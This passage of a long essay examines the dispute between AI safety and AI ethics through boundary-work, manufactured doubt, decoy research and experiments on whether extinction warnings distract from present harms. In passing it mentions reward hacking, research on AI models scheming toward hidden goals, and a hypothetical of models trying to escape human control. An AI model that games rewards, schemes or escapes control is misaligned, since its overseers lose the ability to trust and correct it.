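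A stronger framework could count as securitization. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think that governments would probably have to securitize AI before they could register, monitor and control every system above a certain capability. If a leader imposed such controls overnight by decree, scholars could easily call them exceptional. If legislatures spent years debating a treaty that imposed the same controls, Roe could call that ordinary politics, while Floyd would still ask whether the threat was real enough to justify the harm.

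## Boundary-work between AI safety and AI ethics

Lawmakers who want to know whether AI threatens humanity must decide which experts to ask. Researchers in AI safety and AI ethics both offer advice, and people on each side have told the public that the other lacks evidence or works on the wrong problem. The sociologist Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, called this kind of dispute boundary-work. Philosophers had tried for more than a century to find a criterion that separates science from everything else. Gieryn pointed out that school administrators and funding agencies draw the line every day, for instance when schools teach chemistry but not alchemy. He wanted to know how scientists persuade them to draw it in one place rather than another.

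### Gieryn's three cases

Experts sometimes draw a boundary to expand into territory that others hold. John Tyndall, who lectured at the Royal Institution in Victorian London, wanted more public money and authority for scientists, and both the Church and the engineers stood in his way. When he argued against the Church, he described science as practical and based on observation. But engineers had built steam engines without much help from scientists, so when he argued against them, he described science as theoretical and worth pursuing for its own sake.

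Scientists may also draw a boundary to expel a rival. In early nineteenth-century Edinburgh, phrenologists claimed to read people's characters from the bumps on their skulls. Anatomists replied that the theory was too vague to test and served religious and political aims. George Combe, the city's leading phrenologist, failed to get a university chair, and the British Association for the Advancement of Science refused him a section for phrenology.

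A third purpose of boundary-work is to protect a field's independence. In 1982 the Reagan administration wanted to restrict scientific publications that might help the Soviet military. A panel of the US National Academy of Sciences answered that universities produce basic knowledge, and that the Soviet Union got its military technology mostly by buying equipment and spying. Yet when the panel hinted that universities needed more money, it stressed how much technology owes to basic research.

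In Gieryn's account, interests help to explain which true description a speaker chooses. Science is both practical and theoretical, so Tyndall could change his emphasis without lying. Gieryn did not accuse any of these people of bad faith, and an expert who does boundary-work may be right about everything they say.

### Who decides what "safety" means?

The clearest attempt at expansion in AI concerns the word "safety", which appears in the names of laws and government institutes. In 2023 Alondra Nelson, who had led the White House's work on a Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, argued that making advanced AI safe includes protecting human rights, social justice and democracy, a definition that makes people who study discrimination safety experts. *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (Albergotti, 2024) reported that Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted different names for preventing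 extinction and for ensuring that banks lend fairly. Yudkowsky guessed that researchers on AI bias were broadening the word to stop efforts to prevent extinction. Nelson told Albergotti that the broad meaning came first and that the British government had narrowed it.

Each side thus accused the other of moving the boundary, but the history doesn't fully support either. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the 2016 paper that set much of the field's technical agenda, dealt with faults such as reward hacking, in which a system finds an unintended way to score well. An engineer could work on these faults without caring much about extinction or discrimination.

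In *Contesting AI Safety*, Wang (2024) sees a use for the vagueness and calls safety a "boundary object", something different groups can work on together without agreeing exactly what it is. President Biden's executive order could cover civil rights, jobs and biological weapons under one heading. But officials eventually have to test for something specific. A model could satisfy SB 1047, the vetoed Californian bill about mass casualties and enormous financial losses, and still discriminate in ways contrary to the Blueprint's principles.

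At the British AI safety summit in November 2023, Vice President Kamala Harris asked whether, when an abusive partner threatens a woman with explicit deepfakes, that is not "existential for her". Such threats are a good reason to act against deepfakes, but they are not existential in the sense used in extinction warnings, and they are not evidence about whether AI could kill everyone. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) discuss a definition that would cover both dangers by counting any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI as AI safety. They find that this definition conflicts with how safety researchers and organisations talk.

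In 2025 the British and American governments dropped the disputed word "safety" from the names of their AI institutes. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute, and the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

### Pseudoscience and pet issues

Some critics have tried to exclude AI safety from respectable research. In *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’*, Gebru (2022) blamed effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with money and careers, for "creating a race to proliferate harmful systems". Shazeda Ahmed, who studies the AI safety community, said on the Overthink podcast (*AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*) that many researchers contest the community's work as "pseudo scientific".

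Safety advocates have been dismissive too. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) collected labels from both sides in *Views on AI aren't binary*. Ethics researchers had called the fear of extinction a fetish and compared it to religion, while people on the safety side had dismissed bias as one of their opponents' "pet issues".

The Edinburgh anatomists' supporters backed their attacks on phrenology with evidence. Combe linked the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, with sexual desire, and expected it to be larger in men. The philosopher William Hamilton measured it and found the opposite, and Combe then said that phrenology dealt only in estimates. A critic who calls AI safety a pseudoscience needs a similar case of researchers making a prediction, seeing it fail and explaining the failure away.

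Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes a paper that comes closer to this standard. The paper compares research on scheming, in which an AI secretly pursues its own goals, with studies from about fifty years ago that claimed to have taught language to apes. It suggests that worried researchers may be reading too much into ambiguous behaviour, as the ape trainers did. It still treats the danger as serious, and favours better experiments over expelling the field.

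### Independence from politics and from companies

Some people in AI wanted to keep bias out of "safety" for a reason much like the National Academy's. Albergotti reported that they feared conservatives would dismiss all of it as "woke AI" if one word covered both biological weapons and the ethnic mix in generated pictures. They presented catastrophe prevention as technical and non-political, in the hope that politicians would leave it alone. But the fight over SB 1047 showed that a law limiting what companies may build is political whatever its purpose.

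On the critics' side, Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf edited a 2024 special issue of the journal *First Monday* on AI and power. Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, quotes their claim that the "power, wealth, and ideology of a small cohort of industrialists" seem to limit what computer scientists can publish. Burrell and Metcalf were defending a space outside computer science where scholars could criticise the industry.

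Some evidence for their claim comes from people who worked on AI inside the companies. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for anything unflattering, and that researchers avoided projects they did not expect to get approved. Another former researcher said that OpenAI set a much lower bar for claims about AI's promise than for claims about its dangers. Two anonymous accounts can't establish how common this is, but if they are typical, the company was not using its research papers to spread fear.

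### Building a field

The same issue of First Monday included the best-known study of how AI safety grew, *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024). Ahmed and colleagues treat people in the field as an epistemic community, a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They describe a typical path in which a computer science student joins a campus group, reads Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, follows online forums, takes a job at an AI company and begins to influence how others think about the technology. They studied four activities that support this path.

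- Web forums and careers advice bring people in. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, ranks problems by how important, solvable and neglected they are, and lists jobs that address them.
- Forecasters estimate when powerful AI will arrive and how dangerous it will be.
- Researchers write papers on making AI safe, and often post work on forums without waiting for peer review.
- Prize competitions pay newcomers to work on the community's questions.

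Shared funding linked these activities. Ahmed told Overthink that the team began with the FTX Future Fund, through which the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried paid for many of the people and organisations involved. His exchange went bankrupt in November 2022, but other donors remained. According to Transformer, the foundation Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the arrival of transformative AI. Transformer discloses that the foundation is also its own main funder. Applications to MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, rose about twentyfold in three years.

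80,000 Hours ranks problems partly by how neglected they are. For anyone who does the same, this growth weakens one of the reasons for working on AI safety, because each new recruit and grant makes the field less neglected. Ahmed thinks the field is no longer neglected and asks what it will do with its power.

Some of the field's institutions keep outsiders at a distance. Even people who work on alignment for a living can join the Alignment Forum, a discussion site, only once existing members trust them. Combe, by contrast, told audiences to examine skulls and judge for themselves, and his opponents thought he relied too much on ordinary people. Academics complain that AI safety relies too much on its friends. Other activities invite disagreement. In September 2022 the Future Fund offered up to $1.5 million for arguments that would greatly change its estimates of the danger from AI. A group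 interested only in protecting its doctrine would be unlikely to do this, although the fund did choose the questions.

The study explains well how a small group's ideas reached governments so quickly. It is less useful for deciding whether AI safety is unusual, because Ahmed and colleagues deliberately left out other communities. AI ethics also has foundations, fellowships and conferences, and Ahmed once worked at the AI Now Institute. Tyndall's successors built British science in much the same way, by securing university posts and government grants. The study also offers little support for suspicions of a plot, since Ahmed says that most of the people she interviewed were very earnest.

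*A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, a sociology paper presented in August 2026, places AI safety in a "space between fields", where universities, companies, charities and governments exchange people and money. It examines experiments, co-authorship and job advertisements, and argues that the field's ambiguities are productive rather than signs of immaturity or deception. If so, a researcher who moves between a university and Anthropic may be valuable to both because she doesn't fully belong to either one.

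### Measuring the divide

Two studies have measured how far apart AI safety and AI ethics are. One emphasises separation and the other finds considerable common ground, largely because the studies classified papers differently and compared different things.

| | Roytburg and Miller | Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 6,442, from 12 conferences, 2020–2025 | 3,550, up to July 2025 |
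| What counts as ethics | Papers that use ethics terms | Everything from the two main AI ethics conferences |
| What counts as safety | Papers that use safety terms | Papers from an earlier review, 35 organisations and selected individuals |
| What they compared | Who writes with whom | The subjects of titles and abstracts |
| Main finding | 83.1 percent of collaborations stay inside one camp | Different emphases, but many shared problems |

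Roytburg and Miller searched 102,329 papers for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, then had a language model discard irrelevant results. They labelled each author by the terms in that author's papers and mapped who had written with whom, keeping only the 4,564 people with at least two papers.

Of these people, 51 percent had used terms from both lists, which is hard to reconcile with two completely separate camps. The published share of collaborations within a camp is 73.5 percent for safety researchers, 68.2 percent for ethics researchers and 83.1 percent overall. These figures are exactly consistent with one another if everyone belongs to one of two camps, so the calculation probably left out people who used both sets of terms or assigned each of them to one camp. In such a network, people who ignored the divide when choosing collaborators would still work within their own camp about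 51 percent of the time.

The method also produces some of the excess. Authors are labelled by the words in their papers, so two people who have only written together get the same label. Roytburg and Miller checked their result by shuffling the labels at random, but shuffling removes this built-in agreement along with any real preference for one's own camp. A better test would label authors by their earlier work and then see whom they wrote with next.

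They also report in their abstract that 5 percent of papers carry more than 85 percent of the links between the camps, but their detailed results are about authors. The best-connected 5 percent of authors lie on 88.1 percent of the shortest chains of co-authors between a safety researcher and an ethics researcher. When the safety and ethics labels are shuffled, the figure is still 86.4 percent, so the concentration has little to do with the divide and comes from a few prolific people who connect the others. Chains of up to five steps link 23.6 percent of pairs of safety researchers, 16.9 percent of pairs from different camps and 15.0 percent of pairs of ethics researchers. By that measure, ethics researchers are slightly closer to safety researchers than to one another.

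The choice of sources affects who appears in the study. Roytburg and Miller told the language model to count a method for making chatbots less harmful as safety research, and they left out preprints, which excludes much of what Ahmed and colleagues' community writes. They therefore mostly compared engineers who make models reliable, many of whom may have no opinion about extinction, with researchers who study fairness and accountability.

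Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh sorted papers by where they came from, so an article about extinction counts as ethics if its author presented it at an ethics conference. This makes the fields look more alike, while choosing well-known safety organisations such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute probably makes them look more different. They found that both fields study opaque models, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance and malicious use. Safety papers have also grown more similar to ethics papers, although they warn that AI writing tools may be making all papers sound alike. One of the two researchers assigned all the categories, using only titles and abstracts. Their result is compatible with Roytburg and Miller's, since two groups can work on the same problem without collaborating.

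Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also describe four ways in which people deal with the divide:

- In radical confrontation, each side tries to discredit the other.
- In disengagement, people refuse to discuss the disagreement, often in the name of neutrality.
- In compartmentalised coexistence, they share conferences but talk past each other.
- In critical bridging, they set out their differences openly and work together on shared problems.

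Roytburg and Miller recommend bridging, but they did not count how often people take each approach or test which works best. Confrontation is the most obvious boundary-work, but a conference that puts fairness and alignment in separate sessions also draws a boundary. People who try to bridge the two fields also have something to gain, because they become more important if others agree that the fields need joining. Roytburg and Miller addressed their own paper to a new association that exists partly to join them.

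### Surveys that speak for a field

The 2023 extinction statement carried weight because so many experts signed it. Critics can respond with figures from a survey by a University College London team, which asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries, "What worries you most about AI?" Karanam, who hand-coded most of the responses, reports that only 3 percent named existential risk and calls the results a "clear corrective" to media hype about it. Malicious use came first with 10.6 percent, followed by misuse, misinformation and the effect on jobs.

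The survey is good evidence that most AI researchers are not preoccupied with extinction, but how small that worry looks depends partly on the categories. The team coded existential risk (3.4 percent), alignment and control (4.0), advanced AI (2.0) and human disempowerment (1.0) separately. Together they come to at most 10.4 percent, about the same as malicious use, and possibly less because one answer could fall into several categories. That total also includes people who worry about misaligned AI without expecting it to kill anyone.

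Which question a survey asks matters even more. A person can worry most about losing her job and still think that AI has a one in twenty chance of killing everyone. When AI Impacts asked 2,778 researchers in 2023 how likely AI was to cause extinction or something similarly bad, the median answer to one version of the question was 5 percent. An advocate can therefore report that researchers hardly think about extinction, or that a typical researcher considers it far more likely than any risk of death people would accept when flying, and both reports can be accurate.

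Karanam says the answers are valuable as evidence of researchers' perceptions, not as predictions. The same caution applies to the AI Impacts figure, and both surveys predate the large advances of 2026.

### Different problems or rival claims?

Some of the distance between AI safety and AI ethics probably comes from specialisation rather than a fight over authority. Heart surgeons and dermatologists seldom write papers together for the same reason. Someone who studies hiring software needs to know employment law, while someone who studies whether a model hides its goals needs to look inside the model. Bristow and colleagues think that much of the quarrel stems from a factual disagreement about how likely people are to lose control of AI, and they add that there are far more than two positions.

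Training matters too. For *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers and interviewed 17. Those with technical backgrounds tended to place less value on experiments and interviews with people, and to collaborate less across disciplines. Everyone complained of too little time and money. A computer scientist who has never run an interview study may undervalue one without trying to gain at the expense of those who do.

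The most informative cases are those where both camps work on the same problem, because a difference in subject can't explain why they ignore each other. One such problem is explaining how a model reaches its answers. University researchers who study language complained to the publication Transformer that newcomers from AI safety did not engage with the established conferences and kept reinventing existing methods. The cause could be rivalry, haste or ignorance, and we can't tell which by counting co-authors. A historian would need to find out whether the newcomers knew of the older work and what they told their funders about it.

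The camp that wins official attention could still be wrong. Combe lost in Edinburgh, and bumps on the skull do not reveal anyone's character. But phrenologists also taught that different parts of the brain do different things. That idea turned out to be largely correct, and physiologists kept a version of it while continuing to exclude the phrenologists.

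## Agnotology: manufactured doubt and decoy research

Edinburgh's anatomists and phrenologists were both trying to find out how the brain works, whatever else they hoped to gain. Agnotologists study how people come to know less than they could. Robert Proctor, a historian of science at Stanford University, coined the word "agnotology", and Proctor and Schiebinger (2008), in *Agnotology*, collected early case studies. Proctor describes three sources of ignorance:

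- Nobody has found the answer yet, as with the origin of life.
- People looked elsewhere. European colonisers brought home quinine and potatoes but ignored the plants that women in the Caribbean used to end pregnancies, because their governments wanted larger populations.
- Someone works to keep others from knowing, as cigarette makers did.

Critics who compare AI companies with tobacco companies are usually alleging deliberate deception, which takes far more evidence to prove than neglect.

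### What the cigarette makers did

In 1953 the cancer researcher Ernest Wynder and his colleagues reported that tobacco tar gave mice fatal cancers. That December the heads of all but one of the major American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York. According to PBS's *A Council of War*, they feared that such studies could destroy their industry. They worked with the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton to set up a research committee, later called the Council for Tobacco Research. In *To Know or Better Not to*, Fernández Pinto explains how the industry used ordinary scientific habits, such as admitting uncertainty and hiring eminent people, for its own purposes.

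The tobacco companies began by demanding more evidence. In January 1954 they published a statement in 448 newspapers that denied there was any proof that smoking caused lung cancer and promised money for research, according to Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee*. They then found fault with every kind of evidence. They dismissed studies of smokers as mere statistics and said tar contained only "mouse carcinogens". Conclusive proof would have required giving people cancer on purpose. A 1969 memo from the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson contains the line "Doubt is our product".

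The companies also recruited friendly experts. Clarence Cook Little, the committee's first scientific director, was a well-known geneticist who already thought cancer had genetic origins. R. J. Reynolds later hired Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, who held a similar view. Both men sincerely disagreed with most scientists, so the companies could give them money and an audience without needing them to lie.

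Their third method was to pay for sound research on other subjects, which Proctor calls decoy research. Little's committee funded work on heredity, infection, nutrition, hormones and stress, and lawyers screened the applications. Galison and Proctor, in *How Industry Weaponizes Science and Sows Doubt to Serve Their Agenda*, put the council's spending at $450 million. The money supported more than 7,000 papers, and scientists who received it later won at least ten Nobel Prizes. The council generally let them publish whatever they found. Because the bias lay in the choice of questions, readers could not detect it from any one paper.

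A health official can prove that smoking is dangerous, but she can't refute decoy research on asbestos and air pollution, because both do cause lung cancer. A true finding about one cause can lower a reasonable person's confidence in another. Suppose a newspaper reader in 1955 thinks there is an even chance that smoking causes lung cancer and, independently, an even chance that air pollution does. She assumes the disease will become more common if and only if at least one of them is a cause. When she learns that it has become more common, three equally likely possibilities remain: smoking alone, pollution alone, or both. Her confidence that smoking is a cause rises from 1/2 to 2/3. If a study then convinces her that pollution is a cause, only "pollution alone" and "both" remain, and her confidence in smoking falls back to 1/2. Her reasoning is correct and the finding is true, but the tobacco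 companies chose which finding she would hear about.

Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway followed these methods from tobacco to climate change in their 2010 book *Merchants of Doubt*. Seitz went on to dispute global warming, as did the physicist Fred Singer, who wrote in 1990 that the science was "too uncertain to justify drastic action", the kind of statement that later made Latour worry about his own work. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues note in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) that Exxon's own researchers had been forecasting the warming accurately since the late 1970s. Oreskes and Conway attribute all this only partly to money. Seitz and Singer had made their careers in the Cold War and feared that environmental regulation would lead to socialism, so an investigator who looked only for payments would have missed much of the explanation.

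### Extinction warnings as a decoy

Tobacco companies denied that their product was dangerous, whereas the heads of several AI companies have said that theirs could kill everyone. Kayser-Bril (2026) draws this contrast in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, written for AlgorithmWatch. He points out that technology companies still use doubt to defend social media. In a March 2026 trial, experts from Meta and YouTube argued that the evidence was too weak to blame their products for addiction. He argues that when executives discuss AI, they talk about future threats instead, which makes discrimination and deepfakes seem minor and suggests that only the people who build the systems can control them.

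His case rests largely on timing. He writes that American and European policy documents from before 2023 never listed societal collapse among the risks of AI. Ursula von der Leyen quoted the extinction statement in a September 2023 speech, in which she also praised the voluntary rules that companies had drawn up in the United States. He says she pushed to weaken the EU's AI Act a few months later.

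The record does not fit this account neatly. A White House report of October 2016 did mention that superintelligent machines might leave humans extinct, but concluded that this should have little effect on policy at the time. After von der Leyen's speech, the EU passed the AI Act, with extra duties for the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models. In November 2025, more than two years after the speech, the Commission proposed delaying and simplifying parts of the Act, citing mainly the burden on business. Kayser-Bril also imagines a secret meeting of AI executives in the spring of 2023, like the one at the Plaza, but thinks it more likely that they noticed how well the message worked and kept using it. He has no documents to support either version.

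Decoy research is a better comparison than manufactured doubt, but it doesn't fit well either. Tobacco companies pointed to other causes of lung cancer, such as asbestos, which gave smokers some reason to think cigarettes were less to blame. An extinction warning is about another harm from the same product. Hearing that AI might kill everyone gives no one a new reason to doubt that facial recognition led to Robert Williams's arrest. The warning could protect a company only by drawing attention, money or legislators' time away from such cases, and researchers can test whether it does.

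Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe decoy research that is much closer to the tobacco industry's. Facebook's researchers published a study arguing that users were more responsible for polarisation than the company's algorithm. Google, Facebook and Twitter supported research on labels and "nudges" to discourage users from sharing falsehoods. This research may be sound, but it directs attention to what users do and away from how companies design their platforms.

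Meta's researchers also seem to have accepted weaker evidence for good news. In one study of well-being, they counted a benefit as significant if chance alone would produce so large an effect less than 10 percent of the time. A later study with outside academics found that people who left the platform voted for Donald Trump 2.6 percent less. The probability of getting such a result by chance rose from 1.5 to 7.6 percent when the team corrected for the many effects it had tested, so they reported no significant effect. The correction is good practice, but the result would still have counted as significant under the threshold used in the well-being study.

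A company that copied the tobacco method would therefore be more likely to fund studies of how people misuse chatbots than of how chatbots might end the world. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, found a similar pattern in AI companies' occasional risk reports, which deal almost entirely with malicious users and leave out harm from the companies' own pursuit of profit.

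### Undone science

Companies can also keep people ignorant by not studying a subject. The sociologists David Hess and Scott Frickel use the term "undone science" for research that campaigners or affected communities want but nobody funds. Strauss and colleagues looked for such gaps in 1,178 papers on the safety and reliability of generative AI, published between January 2020 and March 2025 by researchers at five companies and six American universities. The companies increasingly concentrated on aligning and testing models before release, and left research on bias to the universities. Only 4 percent of company papers dealt with high-stakes areas such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion.

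The figure for the universities was 6 percent, so the companies' choice of subjects can't be the whole explanation. Academics may lack the data, because companies keep the records of how people use their systems, and in that case secrecy would matter more than funding. Alignment, in this study, means adjusting a trained model to behave as its makers want, which also makes it a better product. Companies would have a commercial reason to work on it even if nobody had mentioned extinction, and paper counts don't show whether they also meant it as a distraction.

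Funding for research on AI extinction risk doesn't closely match the tobacco pattern either. Much of it comes from the foundation Coefficient Giving, although its main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic.

The evidence of deliberate neglect is better at Meta. Four employees gave Congress internal documents and said company lawyers had advised researchers to avoid trouble with regulators by not collecting sensitive data about children who used Meta's virtual reality headsets. They also alleged that Meta had deleted evidence of harm. Meta said any deletions would have protected children's privacy.

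### Doubt about extinction

People who take the extinction argument seriously have used the tobacco comparison too. In 2023, Jacobin's *Big Tech Is Taking Cues From Big Tobacco’s Playbook* accused technology companies of promoting AI through universities with little regard for a possible catastrophe.

Seth Baum, who studies global catastrophic risks, developed this idea in 2018. He defined politicised scepticism as doubt that people express in public for some purpose other than understanding the subject better. A company might encourage doubt about superintelligence to avoid regulation. A computer scientist might do so to protect the field's funding, because earlier promises about thinking machines ended in embarrassment and budget cuts.

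Baum gave several reasons to expect such doubt to be persuasive. Many of the relevant experts build AI for a living, whereas the researchers who linked smoking to cancer did not work in the tobacco industry. Many computer scientists were already sceptical without being paid to be. Nobody could settle the question by experiment, because that would require building a superintelligence. Some of the companies involved, such as Google and Facebook, also influence what the public reads. But he found only hints of politicised scepticism at the time, and took no position on whether the sceptics were right.

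He also thought that companies might do the opposite and express concern about superintelligence to look responsible and avoid regulation. Because his account covers both denying the danger and proclaiming it, neither response could count against it.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, think that the demand for more evidence has now reached AI. Members of Congress who opposed SB 1047 wrote that there was little scientific evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties, and Governor Newsom appealed to empirical evidence when he vetoed the bill. Seventeen researchers published an article calling for "science- and evidence-based" AI policy, but five of them, including a vice president of AI research at Meta, had not disclosed their ties to companies. The publishers later added a note that several authors had unlisted affiliations,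 without saying what these were.

Casper and colleagues invite readers to guess which of three quotations came from the debates about tobacco, climate change and AI. The quotations are hard to tell apart, but this proves little, because honest people say the same things when evidence is thin. The tobacco quotation comes from a cancer doctor who asked Congress for more evidence in 1965, a year after the US Surgeon General had reported that smoking caused lung cancer. No comparable finding existed about AI and extinction when Newsom vetoed the bill. Opponents of regulation can also demand more evidence of present harms. For example, Jacob Helberg, an adviser at Stanford, said there had not been "massive evidence" of discrimination by AI.

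Casper and colleagues argue more convincingly that if legislators wait for proof of danger before requiring companies to test their systems and report the results, the proof may never arrive, because the companies hold the data. They would start with disclosure rules, which would help people who study discrimination as much as people who worry about extinction.

Industry money has also funded Leading the Future, a political fund that started with more than $100 million from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Slashdot's *Pro-AI Group Launches First of Many Attack Ads for US Election* quotes the Washington Post describing the fund's goal as "to quash a philosophical debate" over the risk of AI overpowering humanity. For a campaign run by the fund's sister group, Build American AI, marketing agencies offered influencers deals such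 as $5,000 for a TikTok video presenting China's progress in AI as a threat to Americans, according to the newsletter Obsolete. This campaign directs viewers to a different danger without disputing the extinction argument, so it resembles decoy research more than manufactured doubt.

### Documents and independent evidence

Two kinds of evidence made the case against the tobacco industry convincing. Medical research independent of the companies established that smoking kills, and the industry's own documents, exposed by lawsuits and whistleblowers, showed that companies had known their products caused cancer and addiction. In 1963 the industry's lawyers wrote privately that most of the committee's research was "not designed to specifically test the anti-cigarette theory". *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* dates the first published research on the industry's documents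 to 1995.

Historians needed both the tobacco industry's internal documents and evidence that cigarettes were harmful. They could learn from the documents, but not from the research itself, why the industry had paid for thousands of respectable papers on viruses and genetics. If cigarettes had been harmless, documents about protecting sales would have shown nothing worse than ordinary business. Saying that a company produced ignorance implies that there was something to know, so agnotologists can't set aside the question of whether a claim is true, as sociologists who follow the symmetry principle often can.

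| Accusation | Independent evidence of the danger | Internal documents revealing a plan |
|---|---|---|
| Tobacco companies hid the harm of smoking | Conclusive | Many |
| AI companies use extinction warnings to hide present harms | Strong for some harms, such as wrongful arrests | None known |
| AI companies spread doubt about extinction to avoid regulation | Disputed | None known |

The leaked Meta documents are the nearest equivalent to the tobacco papers, but they concern children's safety on social media and in virtual reality. One private message about extinction is Altman's 2015 email to Musk, in which he doubted that anyone could stop AI development. The email is consistent with what he was saying in public that year, whereas tobacco executives' private views contradicted their public ones. But a single email can't explain why Altman signed the extinction statement eight years later,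 and further lawsuits may reveal more.

A memo in which an AI executive proposed talking about extinction to delay rules on discrimination would strongly support Kayser-Bril's argument, but it would leave open whether AI could kill everyone. By contrast, if a company kept secret records of its models trying to escape human control while paying for advertisements that called the danger imaginary, those records would reveal the company's dishonesty and also be evidence for the extinction argument.

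## Whether extinction warnings distract from present harms

Extinction warnings could draw attention away from present harms even if nobody planned it, so researchers can test the distraction charge without seeing companies' private memos. The charge became common in the weeks after the 2023 extinction statement. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to such critics, quotes a Nature editorial that urged people to stop "talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". In Scientific American, Hanna and Bender accused AI companies of publishing research reports that "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios". Both are claims about cause and effect, and they need evidence separate from the evidence on whether AI could kill everyone.

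### The charge in premises

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, turn the charge into an argument with two premises:

1. Discussion of existential risk from AI has four effects: it increases hype and investment, it lets technology executives dominate the policy debate while they call for self-regulation, it leads companies to frame public discussion around future risks, and it leads politicians to focus legislation on future AI.
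2. If the discussion has these effects, it distracts from the real harms that AI causes today.

The conclusion is that it does distract from them. Swoboda and colleagues ask three questions about each effect.

| Alleged effect | Does it exist? | Does the discussion cause it? | Would it distract? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More hype and investment | Yes: funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion | No evidence; the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation | Not necessarily, since money can also pay for work on present problems |
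| Executives dominate the debate | Partly; academics and civil society groups also speak | Probably not; executives were already rich and powerful | It could, when they resist regulation |
| Companies talk about future risks | Little evidence; Google publicly apologised for biased images | Little evidence; OpenAI allegedly stopped staff from reporting safety risks | It could, if companies played down present harms |
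| Politicians legislate for the future | Mostly not; Governor Newsom signed bills on deepfakes | No; he vetoed the bill on catastrophic risk | It could in principle |

They conclude that the charge is largely unsupported but concede that some trade-offs are real. For example, someone worried about bias may want developers to clean their training data, while someone worried about extinction may think this achieves little.

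Risto Uuk, the second author, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the March 2023 letter asking for a pause in AI development. His employer would suffer if people came to see extinction warnings as a distraction. Readers can still check the argument without trusting him, and some parts are stronger than others. The fourth row is the most convincing, because Newsom received bills of both kinds and signed those about present harms. The first row is weaker, because Altman's remark about Yudkowsky's influence on DeepMind and OpenAI is some evidence that warnings attracted investment years before ChatGPT. In the third row, Google's apology shows only that a company will discuss a present harm after newspapers have reported it.

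A warning could also distract in ways other than these four effects. For example, a foundation might read the extinction statement and change what it funds. Warnings could displace three things, and studying each requires different evidence. To study public concern, researchers can show warnings to randomly chosen people and measure what they worry about afterwards. To study policy attention, they can look at what legislators discussed and passed, and why officials chose those subjects. To study money and research effort, they need records of grants and careers, and some idea of what the donors and researchers would otherwise have done.

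Swoboda and colleagues take much of their evidence from Erich Grunewald's (2023) post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Attention on AI X-Risk Likely Hasn't Distracted from Current Harms from AI*. Grunewald complained that people on both sides asserted their view without checking it. He collected five kinds of evidence: new policies, Google searches, the social media followers of AI ethics advocates, funding, and a comparison with environmentalism. He considers each weak on its own. Grunewald works in AI governance and says he is closer to the safety side.

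### Public concern

The best evidence on public concern comes from Hoes and Gilardi's *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants in total. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

Each participant was assigned to one of four groups. Three groups read five news headlines with short opening texts, about existential risks, present harms or benefits of AI. The fourth group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that the groups would differ in what they read about and not in how it was written. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would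 be. These are the changes that the headlines about existential risk produced:

| What participants rated | Scale | First measured | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 (first experiment) | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1–5 | +0.18 (first experiment) | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 1–10 | +0.36 (second experiment) | +0.07 |
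| Impact of present harms | 1–10 | −0.42 (second experiment) | +0.11 |

If warnings distracted people, the last three rows should contain negative figures, but they contain only one. Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses, so some results would look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, only the two figures in the first row and the +0.18 were clearly different from zero. The −0.42 narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance.

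That negative result is what the distraction charge predicts. It did not recur in the larger third experiment, whose published figures imply that a fall of more than about 0.2 points is unlikely. But the third experiment did not exactly repeat the earlier one, because it included no Britons and its participants rated every statement instead of just one. In all groups, people thought AI more likely to cause present harms than existential ones.

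A survey experiment like this cannot measure the effect of hearing warnings for years, or show whether any effect lasts a week. It also adds a warning without displacing other coverage, whereas an editor who puts extinction on the front page may have to drop a story about wrongful arrests. Finally, participants rated each danger separately and could call all of them serious, but legislators with limited time have to choose among them. The LessWrong post *worries about ai are usually complements not substitutes* therefore goes too far when it cites the experiments and says the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's announcement, where she said that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

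A smaller experiment supports the same conclusion. AI Safety Fundamentals, which runs courses on AI safety, published a survey of students in which prompting them to think about AI safety raised their support for solving AI ethics problems. Students who worried more about AI safety also tended to worry more about AI ethics.

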